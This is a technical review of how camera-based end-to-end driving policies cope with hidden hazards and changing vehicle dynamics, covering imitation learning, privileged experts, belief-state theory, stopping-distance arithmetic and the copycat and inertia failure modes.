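# Robustness of Vision-Based End-to-End Driving Policies to Partial Observability and Changing Vehicle Dynamics

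## What a camera-based driving policy sees and controls

A vision-based end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands or a short path for the car to follow. Engineers train the whole network to drive, whereas the older, modular approach uses separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and steer along it. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or low-level control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can use driving errors to adjust every layer of the network, back to the one that reads the pixels. The network may still contain parts that find lanes or other cars, as long as they are trained together.

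Partial observability and dynamics shifts can each cause a policy that handles ordinary roads well to fail. Partial observability means that the cameras don't show something that matters, such as a child behind a parked van. In a dynamics shift, the car responds to steering and braking differently from the car in the training data, for example because it is carrying a heavy load or is on ice. Both problems affect the choice of speed, since a safe speed depends on how far ahead the cameras show the road and how quickly the car can stop.

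The history begins with Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, which describes a 1988 network with 29 hidden units that steered a van along a 400-metre woodland path at half a metre per second. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained NVIDIA's PilotNet, which has about 250,000 parameters, to steer from one front camera. Current networks are more than a thousand times that size. One is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model whose image-reading part alone has 353 million parameters. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Lao Siji* to follow a route through junctions.

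The label "vision-based" covers different sets of sensors. ALVINN had a laser range finder as well as a camera, although Pomerleau noticed no loss in driving when he replaced the range image with a constant, empty one. The network in *AutoE2E* (Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group, 2026) receives six camera views, a detailed road map and the chosen route. Many research systems add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while a camera-only network has to infer it. Some simulator studies replace images with an overhead map that shows every vehicle, including those hidden from view. Success with a map or lidar is therefore little evidence of what cameras alone would have managed.

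### Three kinds of output

A policy can directly output a steering angle with throttle and brake commands or, in simpler simulators, a steering angle with an acceleration. These outputs go straight to the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes, so the network must have learned how this particular car responds. Chen and colleagues point out that the network becomes specialised to the dynamics of its training car, which hinders its use on another. NVIDIA's engineers met the same difficulty on real roads. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a real car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road.

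Their remedy was to output a trajectory and let an independent controller follow it. Most current research does something similar with waypoints, the positions that the car should reach at set future times. The spacing of waypoints therefore also fixes the speed, whereas PilotNet's points were one metre apart and fixed only the route. The controller then converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) pass the waypoints from a camera-and-lidar network to a PID controller, which computes each command from the current tracking error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The PID controller in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026), another camera-and-lidar system, steers toward the sixth point of the plan and caps the throttle at 0.55, so the car may never reach an acceleration in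 the plan.

Trajectory-following can give the consistent behaviour across vehicles that Bojarski and colleagues expected, but only while the vehicle can follow the trajectory. When Gao and colleagues sent their network's raw plan straight to the simulator's tracking controller, some plans required more deceleration than the brakes could give. The controller, which put no penalty on steering, compensated by turning the wheels, and the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. They now take the path from the network but set the speed in a separate, hand-written layer, which uses the lowest of the planned speed, a limit for the curvature ahead and a limit for the vehicle in front. Without the limit for the vehicle in front, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. Much of this end-to-end system's safety therefore depends on the hand-written layer.

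A policy can also output a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so it is zero on a straight road and 0.02 per metre on a bend with a 50-metre radius. The 2016 PilotNet used curvature to make its steering label independent of the car's geometry, and left speed to the car's adaptive cruise control. When a policy outputs both values, a controller finds the wheel angle and pedal positions that produce them, but it has no stored path to return to. If the car runs wide, the sideways error grows until new images show it and the network outputs a different curvature.

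*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in openpilot. During training, a separate vehicle model turns the requested curvature and acceleration into motion, including effects such as delayed steering and wind, so that the policy trains on many different vehicle responses (domain randomization). In the road deployment, the camera network controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control with radar handled speed. AutoE2E outputs 6.4 seconds of acceleration and curvature and adds them up into a path. Every tenth of a second, the speed changes by acceleration times 0.1, and the heading by speed times curvature times 0.1. This calculation leaves out tyres, mass and delay, so the controller that follows the path has to handle them.

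### Learning to drive, and measuring it

Most policies learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, human or simulated, and adjust the network until its output for each recorded image is close to what the expert did. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Its well-known weakness is that a small steering error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the network has no examples to follow and makes a larger error. Pomerleau wrote that the network must be trained on recovering from mistakes as well as on driving accurately. PilotNet's engineers later shifted and rotated their recorded images and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

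Another remedy is to let the policy drive in simulation and have an expert label the situations it gets into. Gao and colleagues do this with an expert that reads the route from a map. Such an expert is called privileged because it has information that the learner cannot sense. When the expert's actions depend on that information, the learner drives worse than the expert. Researchers call this loss the imitation gap.

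Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and changes to collect more reward over time. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Steadily Learn to Drive with Virtual Memory*, taught a policy to keep its lane on a simulated ring road from 64-by-64-pixel images. Their reward subtracts penalties for distance from the centre line, heading error, sideways slip, rapid turning, departure from the target speed, and large steering or acceleration commands. The policy trained mostly inside a learned model that predicted how the scene would develop. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and requires the policy to try unsafe actions, and Chen and colleagues knew of no driving network trained end to end by reinforcement learning alone that matched imitation learning. Developers have since applied it to driving networks that are already trained.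 *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes doing this inside a learned simulator with its own trajectory-tracking module and vehicle dynamics model. The policy then adapts to whichever vehicle that dynamics model represents.

An open-loop test compares the policy's output with what a driver did in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what the camera shows next. Goff and colleagues ran both tests on camera-only steering policies. The policy trained only on recordings had the smallest open-loop error, 0.361 compared with 0.394 for a policy trained in a learned simulator. However, it settled into its lane in only 5 of 24 closed-loop trials, while the simulator-trained policy did so in all 24. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results among published systems. Of the four systems that had never trained in their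 closed-loop simulator, openpilot scored lowest on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM and highest in closed loop, though their speed layer assisted it.

Many closed-loop results are driving scores from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60 and each red light run by 0.70. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is instead 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the infractions' weights), with a weight of 1.0 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.70 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.40 for each red light run.

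A policy that hits four cars, evenly spaced along its route, scores 13 under the older rule if it finishes and 18 if it parks halfway, after two collisions. Competitors noticed this, and CARLA changed the formula to stop them from looking for the best moment to give up. Under the newer rule, the same policy scores 26 for finishing and 21 for parking halfway. Oh and Park use the older multiplying rule, so their scores can't be compared directly with scores under version 2.1.

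### What the cameras may miss

Zhang and colleagues treat driving from one camera as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a true state (positions, speeds, obstacles), the policy receives only an observation produced by that state, and each action changes the state before the next observation arrives. Since one observation does not determine the state, the policy has to base each action on all the observations and actions so far. This history supplies some of the information missing from a single observation, but not all of it.

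A single frame shows where a cyclist is but little about how fast the cyclist is moving, which is easy to recover from a few consecutive frames. Gao and colleagues' network takes eight pairs of frames, 0.2 seconds apart; the openpilot policy of Goff and colleagues uses two seconds of image features, and AutoE2E uses eight time steps over 3.5 seconds. A policy can use the same history to keep track of a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, at least until the last frame that showed the cyclist drops out of the window. The history contains no information about a pedestrian who has been behind the van the whole time. For that case, the policy can only learn to slow down near vans because people sometimes step out from behind them.

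Glare, fog and darkness hide parts of the scene from the camera. Bojarski and colleagues recall in their 2020 account that the small robot car that preceded PilotNet tended to drive towards the sun when the sun was low. They also describe tuning the car in rainy weather for a demonstration in Las Vegas. It drove worse when the sun came out, and retraining on the spot fixed the problem. In that case the lane was probably still visible in the image, but the light was unfamiliar. More data can fix that kind of problem, but it cannot restore a lane marking that glare has washed out completely. The policy then needs another camera, an earlier frame or a lower speed.

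Road friction is even harder to estimate. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force that the tyres can exert along the road, divided by the weight they carry. It is around 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 or less on packed snow or ice. An image may show snow or a wet sheen, but these only hint at the value of μ. The car's motion also provides little information about μ in gentle driving, when a car on ice moves much like a car on asphalt. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports that a disturbance observer, which infers unmodelled effects from the difference between predicted and measured motion, could not recover friction because the tyres reached their limit only for brief moments.

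### What may change in the vehicle

*Beyond Planning* varies a fair range of the properties that can change within one car: mass, engine and brake torque, tyre friction and steering gain (the wheel angle produced for each degree commanded). It also adds a steering bias, a constant offset that pulls the car to one side, and a dead time during which a command has no effect. More properties vary between car models. Oh and Park describe each simulated vehicle by its outer dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase (the distance between the axles), wheel radius, engine torque curve and gears.

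Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators leave it out. *Drifting in the Future* (2026) reports that on a real test car, the actual steering angle lagged the commanded angle by an average of 140 milliseconds, and engine torque lagged its command by 280 milliseconds. At 24 m/s, the car travels 3.4 metres during the steering lag and 6.7 metres during the torque lag.

The bicycle model is the usual simplified description of a car's motion. It merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel, a wheelbase L apart. If neither wheel slips sideways, a steering angle δ gives the path a curvature of tan δ / L, and the heading turns at a rate equal to speed times curvature. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 5 degrees follows a circle with a radius of 32 metres. A van with a wheelbase of 3.5 metres and the same steering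 angle follows one with a radius of 40 metres, and after 15 metres of travel it is about 0.7 metres outside the car's path. A steering gain of 0.8 in the original car also gives a radius of 40 metres, so one could not tell from the path alone whether the wheelbase or the steering gain had changed.

This simple form of the model leaves out mass and friction. Friction is added as a separate limit, which requires speed squared times curvature to stay below μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². On the 32-metre circle, the maximum speed is about 16 m/s at μ = 0.8 and 8 m/s at μ = 0.2. Fuller versions of the model add tyre forces and sideways slip. Chen and colleagues note that most public simulators use a bicycle model or the simpler unicycle model, which has no wheelbase. CARLA, by contrast, simulates a body on four sprung wheels. A policy may do well in a simulator partly because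 the simulated car cannot skid.

### A safe speed for 50 metres of sight

Suppose that the cameras show a straight, level road clearly for a distance d, and that a stationary obstacle may lie just beyond. The car travels at speed v. For a time t, while the computer processes the image and the brakes begin to act, it goes on at full speed and covers v·t. Then it brakes as hard as the tyres allow, at μg, and needs a further v²/(2μg) to stop. It stops in time only if

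v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ d.

With d = 50 metres and t = 0.5 seconds, the highest safe speed is about 24 m/s (88 km/h) at μ = 0.8 and about 13 m/s (47 km/h) at μ = 0.2. The camera sees equally far in both cases. A policy might drive at the dry-road speed on the slippery road because the two roads look alike in the image or because it was trained only on dry roads. The car would then need about 163 metres to stop and would reach the obstacle at about 21 m/s, only about 3 m/s slower than when the obstacle came into view.

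Fog that halves the sight distance lowers the safe speed to 16 m/s on the dry road and 9 m/s on the slippery one. Changes in the vehicle affect the stopping distance instead. If the brakes responded 0.28 seconds later, the safe speed would drop by nearly 2 m/s on the dry road but only 0.5 m/s on the slippery one, where braking accounts for most of the stopping distance. Extra mass matters when the brakes reach their force limit before the tyres reach their grip limit. If a car's brakes can slow it at no more than 0.8 g when empty, adding a quarter to its mass reduces that maximum to 0.64 g and lowers its safe speed on the dry road from 24 to 22 m/s.

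A network trained on driving data can only learn speeds that happen to satisfy this inequality for the sight distances, surfaces and cars in that data, because it does not solve the inequality itself. An engineer can enforce the limit from outside the network with a safety filter, a layer that changes a command when a model predicts an unsafe state, but the filter still requires values for μ and t.

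The distance d can also be shorter than the stretch of empty road the camera shows. Suppose the camera shows 50 metres of empty road between two rows of parked vans, but a pedestrian could step out 15 metres ahead. If the car must be able to stop before that point, d is 15 metres, and the safe speed is 12 m/s on the dry road and under 7 m/s on the slippery one.

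## What theory says about hidden information and an unknown vehicle

Decision theory uses the same method for what the cameras miss and what is unknown about the vehicle. It assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities as new images and data on the car's movements come in.

### States, observations and beliefs

Zhang and colleagues modeled driving from one camera as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, observations o and three functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′, the observation function O(o | s′) gives the probability of each image in that state, and the reward function R(s, a) scores action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling,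 Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for choosing the best actions in such models from operations research into artificial intelligence.

The policy does not have the state, but the history determines how likely each state is. These probabilities together form the belief state b. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

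The sum predicts how the scene has changed, and the factor O gives more weight to the states that fit the new image. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a car's camera records a child walking behind a parked van. Each second the child is there, the child steps into the road with probability 0.3, leaves unseen along the pavement with probability 0.2, or stays behind the van with probability 0.5. If the road is still empty after one second, the probability that the child is behind the van is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. If it is still empty after two seconds, the probability is 0.45. On another street, where the camera recorded nobody going behind the van, the probability might be 0.01. The current images from the two streets can be identical, yet the car should pass the first van much more slowly. A policy that receives only the current image has to choose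 one speed for both.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards, so an optimal policy needs no other input. Computing that policy is intractable in the worst case, even when all the probabilities are known. Driving networks instead receive a window of recent images and have to learn a useful summary of it.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, prove that in a simplified model, the error from using only a window of recent steps can shrink quickly as the window grows. At each step, the observation identifies the state completely with probability 1 − δ and can be anything with probability δ. The expected difference between the true belief and one computed from only the last L steps, summed over all S states, is at most 2 · min{1, √S · (8δ)^(L/2)}. With 10,000 states and δ = 0.01, this limit is 1.28 for four steps, out of a possible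 2, and 0.008 for eight.

That model suits interference that comes and goes, such as a flash of glare, but not a parked van, which looks the same whether or not someone is standing behind it. If two states always produce the same images, δ is at least 0.5, and the limit shrinks with L only if δ is below 0.125. More frames of the side of the van therefore don't help show whether someone is there.

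### The vehicle as part of the hidden state

The vehicle can enter the same calculation. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describe families of tasks that differ only in a few hidden numbers θ, and one of their opening examples is a driver who meets many cars with different handling. For a car, θ might contain the mass, the steering gain and μ. The transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a, θ). Each task starts with a value of θ from a known prior distribution and keeps that value to the end. The belief about θ then follows from the car's movements:

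b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · T(s′ | s, a, θ).

Values of θ that made the observed movement likely gain probability. This version assumes that the agent can measure s. If the camera hides part of the scene as well, one treats the pair (s, θ) as the state of a larger partially observable process:

b′(s′, θ) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, θ) · b(s, θ).

A hidden pedestrian and an unknown road surface thus become parts of one belief. The pedestrian moves and friction can change at the next bridge, but the car's mass normally stays the same for the whole trip, so evidence about it accumulates. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which concerns an agent with an unfamiliar partner, allows a hidden parameter to change by giving it its own transition function, so older data count for less.

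Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their model learned from seven combinations of pole mass and length how such differences affect the motion. It then estimated the hidden parameters of each test combination from 50 data points. Its mean squared error for the pole's angular acceleration was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a model that pooled the data from the seven combinations and ignored the differences, and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for one that used only the 50 points. Averaged over all predicted quantities, though, the new method barely beat pooling (2.6 × 10⁻⁴ against 2.7 × 10⁻⁴). It also had the cart's exact position and speed, which a camera policy would have to infer.

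An agent can also act in order to learn θ. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) adds the history to the state, which turns a problem with unknown dynamics into a larger one with known dynamics, called the Bayes-adaptive decision process. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the optimal policy for this process chooses actions for both their reward and the information they give about θ. "Optimal" here means best on average under the prior. If the prior gives ice zero probability, the agent will never infer that the road is icy, however much the vehicle skids.

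*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) extends the framework to agents that must track a hidden state while learning the model. A camera-only policy in an unfamiliar car faces the same problem. The related *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Continuous POMDPs* approximates the agent's belief with a particle filter, a large set of weighted guesses. Exact solutions take too much computation, and most of the planning algorithms in the 2016 survey are heuristics or approximations.

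### When driving reveals the parameters

The belief about θ changes only if different values of θ predict different motion. If two values give the same transition probabilities for everything the car has done so far, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the prior. Engineers call a parameter identifiable from a set of data if the data can distinguish between its values, and say that a manoeuvre excites a parameter if the resulting motion depends on the parameter's value.

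In the vehicle model of *Beyond Planning*, a steering command c results in an error of b + (k − 1)c, where b is the steering bias and k the steering gain. On a straight road c is zero, so only the bias has an effect. At a constant command of 0.1, a bias of −0.02 and a gain of 0.8 each produce an error of −0.02. At 0.2, the bias still produces −0.02, but the gain produces −0.04. It is therefore possible to tell the two apart on a road with bends of different sharpness, but not on one long, even bend.

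Mass is harder to infer. Suppose the engine should accelerate the car at 2 m/s², but it accelerates at only 1.6 m/s². The car could be 25 per cent heavier than expected, or it could be on a 4 per cent climb. Braking can distinguish the two: when the brakes should slow the car at 4 m/s², the heavier car slows at 3.2 m/s² and the car on the climb at 4.4 m/s². However, ordinary accelerating and braking cannot distinguish the extra mass from an engine and brakes that are both a fifth too weak, because only the ratio of force to mass affects the motion.

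A controller often doesn't need to distinguish a heavier car from one going uphill. The disturbance observer in *Beyond Planning* estimates only the total steering error and the total unexplained acceleration, which is enough to correct the current command. These totals are not enough to predict the next manoeuvre, because the heavier car needs more room to stop and the car going uphill needs less. The observer also stops updating an estimate when the data contain almost no information about it, as with the steering error at low speed.

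That system's engineers had fitted their vehicle model using manoeuvres designed to excite the vehicle's dynamics, such as coasting, sudden steering steps and sine-wave steering of changing frequency. The controller they trained with the model mostly used smooth, moderate throttle, which these manoeuvres had hardly covered, and the model predicted speeds that were too high. They corrected the model by fitting 12 parameters to the controller's own driving. Data for identification should therefore resemble the driving in which the policy will use the result.

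Gentle driving gives only a lower limit on the friction coefficient μ. In the simple model of tyre grip, if a car brakes at a deceleration a without sliding, μ is at least a/g. Braking at 1.5 m/s² shows that μ is at least 0.15, which is true of dry asphalt and of many icy roads. To confirm that μ is at least 0.8, the car has to brake at 7.8 m/s², which is an emergency stop and would make the tyres slide on ice.

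Whether the test is worth the risk depends on the current belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving slowly loses 10 seconds. Driving fast loses no time on a dry road, but on ice it brings a crash risk equivalent to losing 1,000 seconds. A brake test takes 2 seconds and reveals the surface. On ice, it also brings a skid risk equivalent to losing 50 seconds, after which the car drives slowly. If q is the probability of ice, the expected losses in seconds are 10 for driving slowly, 1,000q for driving fast and 2 + 60q for testing. Testing is best only when q is between about 0.002 and 0.13. Above that range, the car should slow down without testing. This agrees with the general point in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that prevents higher future reward.

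### Copying an expert who sees more

Few engineers compute beliefs for a driving network, because it is much easier to train an expert in a simulator with access to the full state and have the network copy it. But the expert's training gives it no incentive to be careful about things that are hidden only from the network.

Take a set of identical images. With probability p they conceal a hazard, and the expert, who sees it, brakes fully (strength 1). Otherwise the expert does not brake (strength 0). The learner has to choose one braking strength b for all of these images. With squared error, its expected loss is

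p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b².

The derivative is 2(b − p), so the loss is smallest at b = p. With absolute error, the expected loss is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b = p + (1 − 2p)b.

This is a straight line in b. It rises if p is below 0.5, so the learner does not brake at all, and falls if p is above 0.5, so the learner brakes fully. Now give errors on the fast side, meaning too little braking, a weight of 1 + κ:

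(1 + κ)p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b.

The slope is now 1 − (2 + κ)p, so the switch to full braking comes at p = 1/(2 + κ). For κ = 3, the value in *Beyond Planning*, this threshold is p = 0.2.

| Probability of a hazard | Braking learned with squared error | With absolute error | With weighted error, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The compromise from squared error can be useless. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s on a dry road, with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. Full braking stops the car in about 9 metres once the brakes act. At a compromise braking strength of 0.3, the car reaches the pedestrian at nearly 9 m/s.

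The weighted loss moves the threshold in a sensible direction, but the right threshold depends on how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary stop. If an unnecessary stop has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty of C, braking is better when pC > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + C). This matches the weighted loss's threshold of 1/(2 + κ) when C = 1 + κ, so setting κ to 3 treats a collision as four times as bad as an unnecessary stop. For a collision 1,000 times as bad, κ would have to be 999, and the car would stop for almost any parked van. A careful human would instead pass the van at a moderate speed, which the expert never demonstrates and no choice of κ produces.

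In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that, in general, a student that imitates a privileged teacher learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the student. In the braking example, the student brakes fully with probability p. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy based on its own observations, that training finds the exact minimum, and that the distribution of training states is fixed. A larger network or more data of the same kind therefore cannot remove the problem. They call the difference between the teacher's and student's policies the "imitation gap"; it does harm only where it lowers the reward.

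Their example has at least three doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the student could learn by trial and error. One of the others, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and goes straight to it. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and receives −2/3 on average, although it could have received 1 by learning the code.

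*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) uses two small grid worlds to show how imitating an expert can fail when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. In the first, the expert knows where the ice is weak and walks straight across a frozen lake. The learner also crosses and averages a reward of −26.6, while walking around the lake would have earned 4. In the second, the learner can press a button to reveal the hazard. The expert already knows where the hazard is and never presses the button, so the learner doesn't either, and it averages −54 where 2 was possible. The equivalent in traffic is creeping forward to see past a parked van, which an expert who sees through the van has no reason to do.

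They also prove that imitation converges to the best policy available to the learner if the learner can reproduce every optimal expert's actions exactly from its own information and training is exact. They also call the first condition identifiability, although here the term concerns the expert's actions rather than the vehicle's parameters, and they consider it unlikely to hold in practice. Reproducing the actions approximately is not enough in general, because even a small remaining difference can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

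### When a longer history closes the gap

If the expert's advantage is that it knows the vehicle, the learner may catch up during the drive. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a hidden context that affects the dynamics and stays fixed for a whole episode, such as a car's mass. It compares off-policy learning, which uses only recordings of the expert, with on-policy learning, which lets the learner act during training. In DAgger, the standard on-policy method, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

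Off-policy learning can fail even with unlimited data when the expert has information the learner lacks, because the learner mistakes its own past actions for the expert's. In one test problem, one of five buttons is correct throughout an episode. Only the expert knows which, and the learner receives unreliable feedback after each press. Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner presses a button at random and the feedback is negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this button is correct should fall from 20 to 10 per cent. An off-policy learner also counts the press itself as evidence, because an expert would probably have pressed the correct button, so its estimate rises to 79 per cent. If it presses the same button again and the feedback is again negative, the estimate rises to 98 per cent.

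In some settings, Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy learner repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only one time in five, even after 2,000 steps. A small change in either error rate could make it fail where it had succeeded. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. A driving policy could make the same mistake as the off-policy learner if it braked gently by chance and then took its own braking as a sign that the expert had judged the road slippery.

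The paper's main theorem bounds the learner's average loss relative to the expert over an endless episode. For on-policy learning, the bound is the remaining error in the actions multiplied by a constant H, the most loss the expert can incur while recovering from a single mistake. For off-policy learning, the bound adds up all the errors since the start, and the paper proves that the loss is that large in some problems. The learner matches the expert only if the history eventually reveals what the learner needs to know about the context and its policy class can use that information.

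These assumptions fit an unknown steering gain quite well. They fit friction badly, since a history of cautious driving may never reveal it. An average over infinite time gives no weight to the first minute, which may contain the first icy bend, and H is of little use if the mistake is a crash. The theorem does not cover the pedestrian behind the van. Swamy and colleagues chose a fixed context because a learner cannot refine its estimate of something that keeps changing and can be observed for only one step.

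### Copying or learning from reward

Another option is to train the policy by reinforcement learning on its own observations, without an expert. Song and colleagues compare this with distillation, which trains a privileged expert and then copies it. They measure how much remains hidden using the decodability error, which is 1 minus the probability that the belief assigns to the most likely state. If the learner has the exact belief and total reward is at most 1, its loss relative to the expert is no more than twice the sum of these errors over all steps. If a van has a 0.1 probability of hiding a pedestrian at each of ten steps, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the total reward can be.

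The guarantee becomes useful when the dynamics are deterministic, because each clear observation then narrows the belief and nothing widens it again. In the model with interference probability δ, distillation over an episode of H steps loses at most a constant times δ, plus 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2). The second term vanishes as the window length L grows. For random dynamics, Song and colleagues construct a case in which the behaviour of expert and learner differs by an amount proportional to δH, up to a maximum, however long the window is. Reinforcement learning can keep improving with a longer window in the same model, but its computing time grows exponentially with L.

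The experiments trained policies for three simulated walking bodies from short stacks of images. Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning. With noise added to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels. Longer stacks did not help DAgger. The experiments did not involve driving, but they suggest that copying a privileged expert should work better for an unknown vehicle mass, which stays constant, than for pedestrians who move unpredictably.

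The choice of expert also affects how well the learner performs. Song and colleagues trained experts under various amounts of motor noise and had learners copy them in an environment with noise fixed at 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. They favour the explanation that noise makes an expert act similarly in similar states, so it matters less which of those states is the true one. For the same reason, a driving expert trained with unreliable brakes might slow down near every van.

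### Changing the loss, the expert or the critic

Weihs and colleagues keep the expert and change the loss. In their method, ADVISOR, an extra output of the network is trained to predict the expert's action from the student's observations. Training relies on imitation where this prediction is accurate and on reward where it is not. The weight on imitation is exp(−αD), where D is the divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the predicted ones, and α is a hyperparameter. On the doors problem, the best ADVISOR variant achieved the full reward of 1, while pure imitation averaged −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning scored 0. In simulated indoor navigation to a given point, the success rate was 88.2 per cent with ADVISOR and 79.0 per cent with pure reinforcement learning.

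When hazards are rare, the basic weighting lets imitation keep most of its influence in the examples where the expert drives past without braking. If the images conceal a hazard with probability 0.1 and α = 1, the weight on imitation is 0.1 in training examples with a hazard but 0.9 in those without, even though the images are identical. Weihs and colleagues mention alternatives that would avoid this by comparing all the states that can produce the same observation. Their thirteen tasks did not include driving.

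Warrington and colleagues' algorithm, A2D, changes the expert as well as the learner. The learner copies the expert, then reinforcement learning adjusts the expert to raise the reward that its imitator would earn, and the two steps repeat. An expert that races past the van loses reward when its imitator does the same and hits someone, so it learns to slow down even when it can see that the road is clear. They prove that A2D converges to the best policy available to the learner, assuming exact optimisation at every step, an expert flexible enough to induce that policy and a learner flexible enough to copy it. The practical version, which approximates these steps, solved both grid worlds and a CARLA scenario with a child behind a truck.

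A2D needs an expert that training can modify, so it can't use a fixed, hand-written one. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) raises this objection and adds that A2D must wait until its expert becomes reliable, and ADVISOR until its extra output does. The paper's own method uses a fixed expert from the start.

Another option is to use the privileged information only to judge actions. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the policy receives camera images, while a second network, the critic, receives the true state during training and estimates how good each action was. Engineers discard the critic before deployment. In the braking example, the critic scores braking +C when there is a hazard and −1 when there is none. Averaged over the identical images, the score for braking is pC − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above the correct threshold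 of 1/(1 + C). The policy can also score well by driving at a moderate speed or creeping forward, because it is not trained to copy demonstrated actions.

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) derives a related method, which imitates recorded actions more strongly the better they turned out. The method estimates how well an action turned out using both the true state and the agent's memory. The paper also proves that temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train a critic from one step to the next, cannot learn the required values from the agent's memory alone.

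A policy trained with a privileged critic still has to explore, because it must try slowing down or creeping forward before the critic can reward those actions. In Warrington and colleagues' two grid worlds, reinforcement learning with a privileged critic failed to find a good policy within the training budget, while A2D found the best policy in both.

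## Simulator experiments in which the cameras miss part of the scene

A simulator records the complete scene, so researchers can withhold one piece of information from a policy and measure how much worse it drives. Networks trained by imitation often drive worse when they are also given past frames, even though those frames can supply information missing from the current image and in theory should never hurt an ideal policy.

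### Why past frames can make driving worse

If an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car's camera records ten frames a second, the expert brakes in all 300 frames and accelerates when the light turns green. A network that receives past frames can infer the expert's last action, and repeating it is wrong only in the frame where the light changes. A policy that reads the traffic light, but misreads it in one frame out of a hundred, makes about three errors, so training on recordings favours the policy that repeats. On the road, that policy never moves off, because its last action was always to brake.

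Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the expert's decisions in the recordings but does not cause them.

A network can also learn to continue the car's current motion without seeing any past frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) gave their network one image and the car's current speed, which it needed to choose whether to accelerate or brake. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary the next moment, so the network learned to associate being stopped with staying stopped. They named this the inertia problem.

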